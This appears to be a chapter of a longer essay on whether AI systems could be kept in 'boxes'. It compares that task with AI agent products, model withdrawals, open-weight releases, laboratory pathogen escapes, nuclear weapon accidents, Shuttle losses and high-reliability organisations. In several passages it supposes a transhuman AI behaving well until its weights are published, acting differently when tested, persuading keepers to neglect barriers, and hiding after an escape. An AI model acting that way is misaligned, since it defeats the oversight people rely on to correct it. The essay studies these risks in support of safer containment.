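An AI has now delivered one of Feynman's gifts, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Nobody had to campaign for others to get access to Claude, because Anthropic already sold it.

In this respect, the story was too optimistic. Feynman's AI has to earn people's trust before anyone gives it money and power, whereas today's developers use their AIs' connections to the world as a selling point. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Meta's chief executive,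 Mark Zuckerberg, reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had signed up for its own agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

Each of these users is the gatekeeper of their own email and bank account, and they give an AI access because it saves them time. No single account matters much to the world, but millions of connected accounts would give an AI more reach than Feynman's had, if the copies ever acted together or if one flaw affected them all.

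This is evidence about what people do with AIs they consider safe enough. They might be much more careful with one they believed could kill everyone. However, the keepers in Feynman's story don't know that their AI is dangerous. They only lack proof that it is safe, and there is no such proof for the agents that companies sell today either.

### Models that somebody held back

The American government has sometimes restricted AI models despite the pressure to release them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes two cases. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

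In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. He also announced a delay to the company's next training run.

These cases show that a government can take a commercially valuable AI off the market, and that a company can decline to sell one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warned that an AI might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, but in June 2026 officials were still willing to withdraw two.

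But the withdrawn models were back on July 1, after 19 days. The case for boxing depends on keepers holding an AI back until they know it is safe, which could take years. Meanwhile, competing AIs would be on sale, and customers would know what the boxed AI could offer them.

Withholding a model from customers is also different from boxing it, because the developer's staff can still use it, and a model that writes code for them can affect the world in many ways. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and he presented even this wait as an experiment.

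### Publishing the weights

The Commerce Department could order the June withdrawal because Anthropic's models run on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Customers send questions and receive answers but never have a copy of the model, so if the company switches it off, it stops working for everybody. The developer can also watch how people use the model, block a particular customer or add a new safeguard overnight. These steps can prevent further harm, though they can't undo what people have already done with the answers.

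Publishing the weights gives up all of these powers at once, because anyone who downloads the file can run the model without contacting the publisher. Deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies. People also make and share modified versions, which may look quite different from the original. A court could order the known holders in one country to delete their copies, but it couldn't find everyone who had one on a disk at home, and a single remaining copy can be duplicated without limit.

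Safeguards don't solve this, since people can train them away, as someone did with Llama 2. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after publication, the developer can warn the world but can't correct the copies already released. A leak or theft has the same effect as publication, so the administrator with the backup tape belongs on Feynman's list.

Companies have strong reasons to use such models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees. The report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal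 contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years, and that is with companies that are known to the authorities and have every reason to obey the law. An AI that had spread this way would also have Feynman's crowd of supporters, made up of businesses that had built their products on it.

There is a serious argument for publishing. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015, they wanted to make AI available to everyone because they feared what one company or person might do with sole control of a very powerful AI. Altman expected many AIs, controlled by many different people, to stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people do now. His view is an early version of the argument that other AIs could stop one that escapes.

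The blogger Scott Alexander answered them in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined people in the 1920s who are so afraid of one country monopolising atomic bombs that they invent a bomb anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and post the instructions to every household. A mistake in building the bomb usually destroys a hemisphere, and somebody makes one within a week. He argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances. A careful developer may spend years testing a design before switching it on, but somebody else can download it and switch it on the same day.

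Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main danger is then that a few people will own it. He thought openness would be disastrous if AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it, or if its makers can't reliably control what it wants. Progress since 2015 has been fast but has passed through many intermediate models, and developers have published some of these without a catastrophe. This is some evidence for the first case, but only for models as capable as those published so far.

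The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so defenders who use closed models have a head start. But a developer could never safely publish a model that can design an unstoppable weapon, however old the model was.

A developer can reduce the risk by offering a model as a service for a year or two before releasing its weights, and looking for dangerous abilities while the model can still be switched off. But customers use a model in fewer ways than people who can retrain it, and an AI that was waiting for an opportunity would have a reason to behave well until its weights were released.

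## What accidents with pathogens, nuclear weapons and spacecraft show

There is no record of anyone keeping transhuman AIs in boxes, but people have spent decades containing other dangerous things at many sites. Laboratories that hold deadly pathogens are probably the closest match, because there are thousands of them and one escape could in principle start a pandemic. Nuclear weapons have a long record without the accident people feared most. For the Space Shuttle, we can compare estimates of the risk with what happened.

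### Four escapes from laboratories

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer called Janet Parker caught the disease in Birmingham, England. She worked one floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus and had never been inside it. She died on 11 September. Her mother had a mild case and recovered. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself while in quarantine.

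The microbiologist R. A. Shooter led the government's inquiry. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, judged that the virus most probably travelled up a service duct into a room where Parker made telephone calls, though a visitor might have carried it to her on hands or clothes. Experts disputed the duct theory when the safety regulator prosecuted the university. The court dismissed the case, and the route remains unknown.

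A government advisory group had approved the laboratory in 1976 although it had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. The group relied on Bedson's reputation and on a long history of safe smallpox work in worse conditions. The work then changed in ways that nobody reported to the group. Bedson became head of his department and left the experiments to a doctoral student who was not among the four people he had named to the inspector. The laboratory was going to give up smallpox at the end of 1978, so its staff hurried to examine 22 extra strains, and Shooter believed that one of these infected Parker. They did some of the work outside the safety cabinet.

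SARS, a severe lung disease, killed 774 people in 2003, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. Between August 2003 and April 2004, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Singapore patient was a student working on West Nile virus. *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection in Singapore*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that investigators found the SARS virus in West Nile samples. The Singapore and Taiwan patients did not infect anyone else.

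In Beijing, SARS spread beyond the laboratory. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public* (2004) cites the World Health Organization (WHO) as saying that the outbreak most likely began with an untested safety step. Workers at the National Institute of Virology had treated the virus to inactivate it in a high-security laboratory, then used it in an ordinary one without testing whether the treatment had worked. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) counts nine cases and one death. The woman who died was a physician who had caught SARS from her daughter, a student at the institute. Later tests suggested that two more workers had caught it in February without anyone recognising it.

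In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle and other farm animals escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, trace the escape to ageing drains that carried waste between two laboratories on the site. Staff knew that the first stage of disinfection, which used citric acid, did not kill all of the virus. The drains leading to the final stage therefore had to be as secure as a laboratory, but nobody had inspected or maintained them properly, and they very probably leaked. The laboratories and the government had discussed replacing them years earlier but had not settled who would pay. Farmers lost whole herds to slaughter, and Britain restricted meat exports for several months.

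The largest toll came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease people usually catch from livestock. In 2019, workers there used expired disinfectant, so live bacteria left with the exhaust and drifted over the neighbourhood. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 10,528 infections.

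### How many escapes, and out of how many

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, news reports and accident databases and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Half of the 309 had the same kind of salmonella, many of them students or staff in teaching laboratories. The review also lists 16 escapes, and in 12 of these the pathogen reached the outside world. Its table lists a mistake in procedure as the cause of ten escapes, an engineering fault as the cause of the one at Pirbright, and no cause for the other five.

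Manheim and Lewis list 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016 involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar precautions. A few of the incidents were deliberate attacks. They think the true number of incidents is considerably higher.

Estimating the chance of failure from a count of accidents requires knowing how many laboratories were working and for how long, which often nobody knows. After the Beijing SARS outbreak, a WHO official told Fleck (*SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*) that it was impossible to know how many laboratories in the world were storing the virus. WHO did know that some were keeping samples at too low a level of containment, according to a statement in USINFO's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004). Anyone estimating the risk over all boxed AIs would have the same problem with N, the number of systems.

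The United States has better figures, because the law requires laboratories to report any theft, loss or release of the pathogens and toxins on an official list. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces this law, had 230 registered organisations and received 273 reports of releases. None led to illness, death or spread outside the laboratory. Laboratories also reported nine losses, eight of which turned out to be mistakes in the records.

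A "release" in these reports is usually much less serious than an escape. Judicial Watch, an activist group that obtained several years of the programme's reports, published a breakdown of 193 releases. In 138 of them, someone had handled a pathogen outside a safety cabinet or other protective equipment. Ten were needle sticks or similar injuries, and four were escaped animals. About two-thirds of the 2018 reports came from laboratories that were not registered, so dividing releases by registered organisations would give a meaningless rate.

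Infections are a better measure than release reports. American laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, and 11 of them involved an infected worker, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Nobody died, and none of the 11 infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with the listed pathogens in 2010. If that number was the same in every year, a worker had roughly a 1 in 6,800 chance of a reported infection each year.

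The record since then looks better. In 2019, 219 release reports included no illness. In 2020 there was one illness among 158 reports, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). Adding the 2024 figures gives one illness in 650 reports, compared with 11 in 639 earlier. Some of this improvement comes from laboratories reporting more of their trivial events. They sent in only 83 reports of any kind between February 2003 and the end of 2006, according to USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007). But infections have also fallen, from between one and two a year to one in these three years, which is harder to explain by a change in reporting habits.

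### Accidents that nobody reports

All of these counts are too low, and an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratory staff suggests by how much. Manheim and Lewis report that the public record contained three laboratory infections in Belgium, while the survey, which covered accidents between 2007 and 2012, found between 74 and 95 more. At least 19 of those involved dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis or rabies.

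Canada provides another check on the count by Blacksell and colleagues, who found only three laboratory infections there in almost 22 years. Canada made reporting compulsory, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years, a rate about 11 times as high. Most of the people infected were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience does not explain the accidents. The same reporting system recorded 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022 (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). Exposures that made nobody ill would mostly have stayed out of the medical journals.

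Workers may stay silent about an accident because they could get the blame and their laboratory could lose its funding. Governments have hidden accidents too. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk after somebody removed a filter for cleaning and a message about it did not get through. Manheim and Lewis put the deaths at more than a hundred. For more than a decade, the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

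If most infections go unrecorded, p, the chance of an escape, is higher than estimates based on official figures. But the unrecorded infections are mostly mild ones that infected nobody else, so r, the chance that people do not recover from an escape, is lower. The chance of a disaster, which is p times r, may therefore not change much. The same may not hold for AIs, because an AI that escapes unnoticed may use the time to establish itself.

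### Bombs that did not go off

Shooter thought that good facilities would have made the bad habits at Birmingham much harder to develop, and that human skill should not replace physical barriers. The long history of nuclear weapons offers a test of that view.

The US Department of Defense lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed, caught fire or dropped bombs by mistake, and a missile blew up in its silo in Arkansas. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and no other country is known to have had an accidental one.

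Procedures helped prevent accidental nuclear explosions. In the early years, crews carried a bomb's nuclear core separately and inserted it only when needed, so many of the bombs in the early accidents could not have produced a nuclear explosion. By the end of the 1950s, newer weapons had the core sealed inside. The Air Force also kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, which made accidents more likely. It ended these flights in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland.

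Design mattered at least as much. A nuclear bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze its core, and they have to go off at several points at almost the same moment to squeeze it evenly. American designers aimed to make weapons "one-point safe", meaning that if the explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is at most one in a million. The explosives went off in all four bombs at Thule, and in two of the four that fell on and near Palomares in Spain in 1966. They scattered plutonium over the ground and ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

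That leaves luck, and the usual example is the crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. A B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, leaked fuel from one wing and broke up in the air. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb fell freely, broke apart on impact and buried itself so deeply that the Air Force never recovered all of it. The other came down by parachute and landed almost undamaged.

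The second bomb had several safety devices against accidental explosion. But most of them worked by detecting a deliberate drop, and the break-up of the aircraft did much of what such a drop would have done. It pulled out the pins, started the timer and opened the parachute. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and that an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have closed it. Searchers found the equivalent switch on the other bomb turned to "arm", though the impact may have done that.

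At Goldsboro, a single event defeated three of the bomb's four safety devices because the designers had not made them different enough to fail independently.

Engineers later changed the design so it no longer depended on recognising a normal drop. They added a switch to the firing circuit that only a particular pattern of signals can close, one that a fire or a broken wire is extremely unlikely to produce. They also added parts that are meant to fail early in a fire or crash, so that the bomb is disabled before the heat can damage the switch. Under the official standard from 1968, an accident should have less than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Weapons with the new system entered service in the late 1970s, but older ones stayed in the stockpile for years afterwards.

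The record alone can't show that the bombs meet that standard. By the rule of three, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion show only that the chance per accident is probably below about 9%, and accidents involving bombs without cores hardly count as trials. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained documents showing at least 700 significant accidents and incidents, involving 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968. These would be much stronger evidence of safety than the official list if most of them had really tested the safety devices, but many were minor.

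So the case for a one in a million chance has to come from the design, as it does for AI boxes whose keepers have no clean trials to cite. Goldsboro is both the best argument for trusting design and a warning about it. The last switch prevented a detonation, but the people who put the bomb on the aircraft had presumably trusted all of its safety devices, and they had not imagined an accident that would affect the bomb in the same way as a deliberate release.

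### What NASA expected and what happened

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA had estimated the risk. Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

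NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, and another seven people in 2003. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, so about 1 flight in 68 ended in a loss. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

Feynman found little support for the managers' number. NASA argued partly that a crewed vehicle must be very reliable, and he couldn't tell whether this meant that the Shuttle was reliable or that it ought to be. He looked instead at the record of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might fail about once in 50 flights, and that great care might bring this below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

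Keepers of 1,000 AIs would need the figure that NASA's managers claimed, 1 in 100,000, to hold the total risk below 1%. If the keepers claimed it and were as wrong as the managers were, p would be about 1.5% and a failure somewhere would be almost certain. The keepers might have better grounds for their claim. But a laboratory head's figure of 1 in 100,000 deserves very little weight without a calculation that outsiders can check.

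The engineers were about right, which is encouraging for the case that careful institutions could hold. Their knowledge existed inside NASA, and a better-run organisation could have acted on it. Before *Challenger*, hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets on several flights. The designers had never meant the seals to burn at all, but managers took the flights' safe return as evidence of a safety margin. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them.

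NASA redesigned the seals, and they never destroyed another Shuttle, but *Columbia* was lost to a different fault. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which they had usable pictures. As with the seals, people had grown used to the fault because earlier crews had survived it.

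The Shuttle also gives a rare measurement of how fast p falls with experience. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned to estimate how dangerous each earlier flight had been. They put the chance of losing the Shuttle at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. So thirty years of work, two investigations and a great deal of money made flights about nine times safer. Even the slower of the two learning curves given earlier for boxes, 0.1/i, would have reached about 1 in 1,350 by the 135th flight.

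The Shuttle may have been harder to improve than an AI box would be, because NASA was stuck with the basic design and flew only a few times a year. Still, anyone who expects the chance of failure to fall as 0.1/i² needs a reason to think that people will learn to contain AI much more easily than NASA learned to fly the Shuttle.

### What such rates would mean for many boxes

The table applies the arithmetic of repeated trials to the records that show how many chances there were for an accident. Shooter reports that after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, a survey found 19 British establishments holding the virus. If all 19 had kept it until 1978, there would have been two certain escapes in 114 site-years. That rate is rough. It looks too high because the period begins and ends with an accident, but some sites probably gave up the virus before 1978,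 so the true rate for those that kept it was higher.

| Record | Failures | Average rate | At least one failure in 100 more trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox escapes from British sites, 1973–1978 | 2 in about 114 site-years | 1 in 57 per site per year | 83% |
| Space Shuttle losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 68 per flight | 78% |
| Undetected or unreported infections at registered US laboratories (Klotz and Sylvester) | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | 1 in 511 per laboratory per year | 18% |
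| Reported infections among approved US workers, 2004–2010 | 11 in about 74,500 worker-years | 1 in 6,800 per worker per year | 1.5% |

The last two rows describe much the same kind of danger. It looks smaller in the last row mainly because a laboratory has many workers.

These figures give an idea of what serious institutions achieved when they knew that failure could kill people, but none of them is an estimate of p for a transhuman AI. Even the best rate per site, 1 in 511 a year, is about 200 times the 1 in 100,000 that 1,000 systems would need. Nuclear weapons may have done far better, but the evidence for that is in their design rather than the count of accidents.

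### How containment fails

People often had a barrier that worked but handled the dangerous material outside it. The Beijing institute had a high-security laboratory, but the virus that probably caused the outbreak had already left it with official approval. Manheim and Lewis list several other cases of the same mistake. In 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax that was supposed to be dead, and 49 of them quickly died. In 2005, workers at Boston University caught tularemia, a dangerous bacterial disease, from a strain they thought was harmless.

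For an AI, the equivalent would be a system that its keepers wrongly judge safe and move to an ordinary computer. Even a mathematical proof that the box is secure would not prevent this. After the Beijing accident, WHO advised rigorously testing every new method of inactivation before relying on it. Such tests may be less reliable for an AI because, unlike a virus, it could behave differently when tested.

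Maintenance failures seem to cause just as much trouble. The drains at Pirbright, the filter at Sverdlovsk and the disinfectant at Lanzhou were all adequate at some point. A box made of software does not wear out, but people change it constantly. An operator who disconnects an alarm for an afternoon's repairs has done roughly what the Sverdlovsk technicians did.

Institutions also failed to act on warnings. In 1966, 12 years before Parker's death, an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox infected 73 people in the same part of England. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the studio and darkroom that Parker later used. People assumed at the time that he had caught it from a traveller, and neither the university nor the health authorities formally investigated how he became infected. When the inspector visited the laboratory ten years later, nobody mentioned the outbreak. WHO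 also inspected the laboratory in May 1978, three months before Parker fell ill, and found that it did not fully meet the recommended standards.

If the 1966 case did come from the laboratory, the same site failed twice in the same way. Other laboratories have also had repeated accidents. A researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague in 2009, and someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax in 2011. A laboratory at the University of New Mexico had accidents with anthrax in both 2003 and 2004. With so many laboratories, some repeats would happen by chance, but they also suggest that some sites are considerably more likely to fail than others, and that a site doesn't always fix its problems after an accident. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors should probably send them back to the sites that have already failed.

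Failures also spread through shared equipment and suppliers. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber used to spray pathogens, which its inventor had called foolproof. The same kind of chamber was involved in accidents at two other universities that year. The most alarming example came in 2004 and 2005, when a company sent about 6,500 laboratories around the world kits for testing whether they could identify strains of influenza. The kits should have contained a harmless strain, but they contained the one that caused the pandemic of 1957, to which most people born since the late 1960s had no immunity. Nobody was infected, but one supplier's mistake had put the same dangerous virus in thousands of laboratories with separate locks and staff.

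### How far the comparison goes

Pathogens do not plan their escapes, so every rate in the table measures how often barriers fail when nothing intelligent is trying to get through them. A transhuman AI could search for a neglected drain, or persuade somebody not to repair it. Given equally good barriers and equal care, it should be more likely to escape than a virus, perhaps very much more likely.

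But pathogens do copy themselves, which makes them a better comparison for AI than a bomb or a rocket. One infected person can start an epidemic, just as one free AI might make a million copies of itself. People stopped most of these escapes. Health officials in Birmingham found, isolated and vaccinated Parker's close contacts, and only her mother caught the disease. The Beijing authorities put nearly 700 people in isolation or quarantine, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, and the outbreak ended after nine recognised cases. The fourth premise of the argument about many systems is that a single escape can do irreversible harm, but so far this has rarely been true even of dangerous things that multiply.

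But each of these successes had causes specific to the disease. Doctors already had a vaccine against smallpox. People with SARS are not infectious before they have symptoms, so officials who traced contacts quickly could isolate them before they infected others. Brucellosis hardly ever spreads between people, which is why more than 10,000 infections in Lanzhou did not become an epidemic. An AI that hid until it was well established would be more like a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms.

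In 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged and infected millions around the world. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action released it, though nobody knows whether the source was a laboratory, a vaccine trial or a weapons programme. Most people over 20 happened to have some immunity from earlier outbreaks, which limited the harm. A single release of a sufficiently contagious virus was enough to get past every health service in the world, which is what pessimists expect of AI.

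A nuclear bomb has to do something very precise to explode, so almost any damage makes it safer. Designers could therefore arrange for it to break harmlessly. A box for an AI doesn't naturally tend to fail safely. Some damage would shut the AI down, but a wrong setting or a forgotten connection would leave it running and give it a way out. Keepers could imitate the bomb designers by making the AI depend on something that disappears when the box breaks, such as a power supply or a licence for its chips that has to be renewed every hour. The AI would then have to find a replacement immediately after escaping.

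A nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would have been a disaster, but the country would almost certainly have survived to learn from it, unless somebody had mistaken it for a Soviet attack. NASA too could lose a Shuttle, spend more than two years finding out why, and fly again. The reduction in the Shuttle's risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90 depended partly on accidents that killed 14 people. If an AI escaped irreversibly, even this slow learning would be impossible.

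If one of these accidents had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the absence of a smaller accident that people would have survived and recorded, such as an accidental nuclear explosion in a remote place.

Some differences make AI easier to contain. Developers can run a weaker AI against a copy of its box as often as their budget allows, while a laboratory can't repeatedly attack its own drains to see when they leak. Developers can also repair every copy of the software in a day, whereas Pirbright could not replace one set of pipes in several years. And they can stop an AI in the middle of a run to examine it, which nobody can do with a Shuttle in flight. These advantages apply to current systems. They help less if an AI recognises the tests, or if the people in charge know about a leak but can't agree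 on who should pay to fix it.

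## Can institutions be careful enough?

Many of the accidents in laboratories and at NASA followed problems that people there already knew about. But some organisations run dangerous operations every day and almost never have a serious accident. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study these, which they called high-reliability organisations. The researchers' findings are probably the best support for the view that institutions could keep every box shut.

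### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

Earlier studies of hazardous, fast-moving organisations had mostly concluded that they would fail spectacularly at some point. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described an apparent exception, a US aircraft carrier. It launches and lands jets about a minute apart, on a short deck crowded with fuel, weapons and very young sailors. The work is so complicated that nobody, on or off the ship, knows every task in it. Small groups each do their own part and talk to each other constantly by radio and telephone. Much of the talk contains nothing new, but experienced people listen to it for anything that sounds wrong.

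The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found daily work surprisingly flexible. Even the most junior sailor on the deck can stop flight operations without asking anyone, and must do so on seeing a danger. The Navy does not punish sailors who turn out to be wrong. In one well-known case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony the next day.

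La Porte and Paula Consolini reported something similar among air traffic controllers in 1991. In quiet periods, the controllers followed the rulebook and the chain of command. In heavy traffic, colleagues gathered behind the busiest controller to watch for conflicts, and people deferred to whoever knew most, whatever their rank.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits. Members of a reliable organisation worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to how people actually do the work, prepare to recover from errors, and let experts make urgent decisions. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds redundancy, continuous training and imagining how things might fail.

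All of these habits would help the keepers of an AI. A junior engineer could stop a run on suspicion alone, and the company would thank them even after a false alarm. But a crew can lose these habits quickly. The US submarine *Greeneville* had civilian guests aboard for a tour in February 2001 when it surfaced under a Japanese fishing-school ship and killed nine people. The sonar operator and a technician had not questioned what their captain was doing, although their jobs required it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, describes the crew as going from high to low reliability within hours.

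The original research also studied the best parts of larger organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's jobs, along with navigation, weapons handling and feeding 6,000 people. A company could likewise have an excellent containment team and a careless sales department that connects the same model to customers' bank accounts.

### Two long safety records

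Commercial aviation has become much safer over half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack each time they board a scheduled flight, averaged over the world:

| Period | Chance of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
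| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, whereas thirty years of work made the Space Shuttle only about nine times safer. Over the same period, by a rough count, the total number of passengers that airlines had ever carried grew twentyfold. With that growth, the slower of the two learning curves for boxes, 0.1/i, would have brought a twentyfold improvement, and the faster one, 0.1/i², a 400-fold improvement. So the risk fell somewhat faster than on the slower curve, but much more slowly than on the faster one, which the optimists' case needs.

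Airlines also learned from crashes, and they still have some. In 2024 they flew about 40.6 million flights and had seven fatal accidents, or one in 5.8 million flights. If each boxed AI carried the same risk as a flight, 1,000 of them would have about a 0.02% chance of a failure. But if each run carried that risk, millions of runs could produce several failures a year, which is too many if one failure is final.

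The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, comes closer to the record that boxing needs. On April 10, 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard, most probably after a pipe burst and flooded the engine room. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months later. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface.

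Workers record each critical part's history from manufacture to installation, and sometimes back to the quarry its metal came from, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building ships. Workers also sign for their work. The manager responsible for a submarine's budget and schedule can't overrule the engineers who set the technical requirements. The Navy changed the safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years before putting them into a single manual in 1974, according to a history of the programme on SpaceRef. Every April, people at bases and shipyards still read out the names of the *Thresher* dead. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson regards these memorials as part of the safety culture (WHRO, 2023).

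The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only one at sea, *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Some of the early losses were primitive boats, so comparison with the old average exaggerates the improvement. But the Navy lost three submarines at sea between the end of the Second World War and the founding of SUBSAFE, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now.

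The Navy's record is strong evidence that an institution can nearly eliminate one kind of disaster after a single terrible accident. But it can't show that the failure rate is as low as containing 1,000 AIs would require. If the Navy has averaged 80 certified submarines, it has had about 5,000 submarine-years without a loss. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,700 per submarine per year.

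Some certified submarines have also come close to being lost. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022) names *Hartford*, *San Francisco* and *Connecticut*, which all survived serious accidents at sea. And SUBSAFE was not designed to stop sabotage. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine *Miami* in dry dock because he wanted to leave work early, and the Navy scrapped it. A transhuman AI trying to escape would pose a threat more like sabotage than like flooding.

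### Why Perrow expected accidents anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He thought a system was prone to this when it combined two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. He called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

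His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see.

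Perrow also argued that such systems need contradictory kinds of management, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires central control and instant obedience. The carrier crews are a partial answer, since they had a strict hierarchy and still let junior sailors act on their own, but they had practised the same operation thousands of times.

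An AI box is complex because it is hard to predict how a large model will behave or how it will interact with the software around it. But the keepers can decide how tightly to couple it to the world. If an AI answers questions through a terminal and nobody acts on an answer for a month, people have time to notice mistakes. An error can spread before anyone reads the logs if the AI acts by itself on thousands of computers. Perrow's theory is therefore a much stronger argument against the agents that companies sell today than against an old-fashioned box. Loose coupling is slower, though, and much of what customers pay for is speed.

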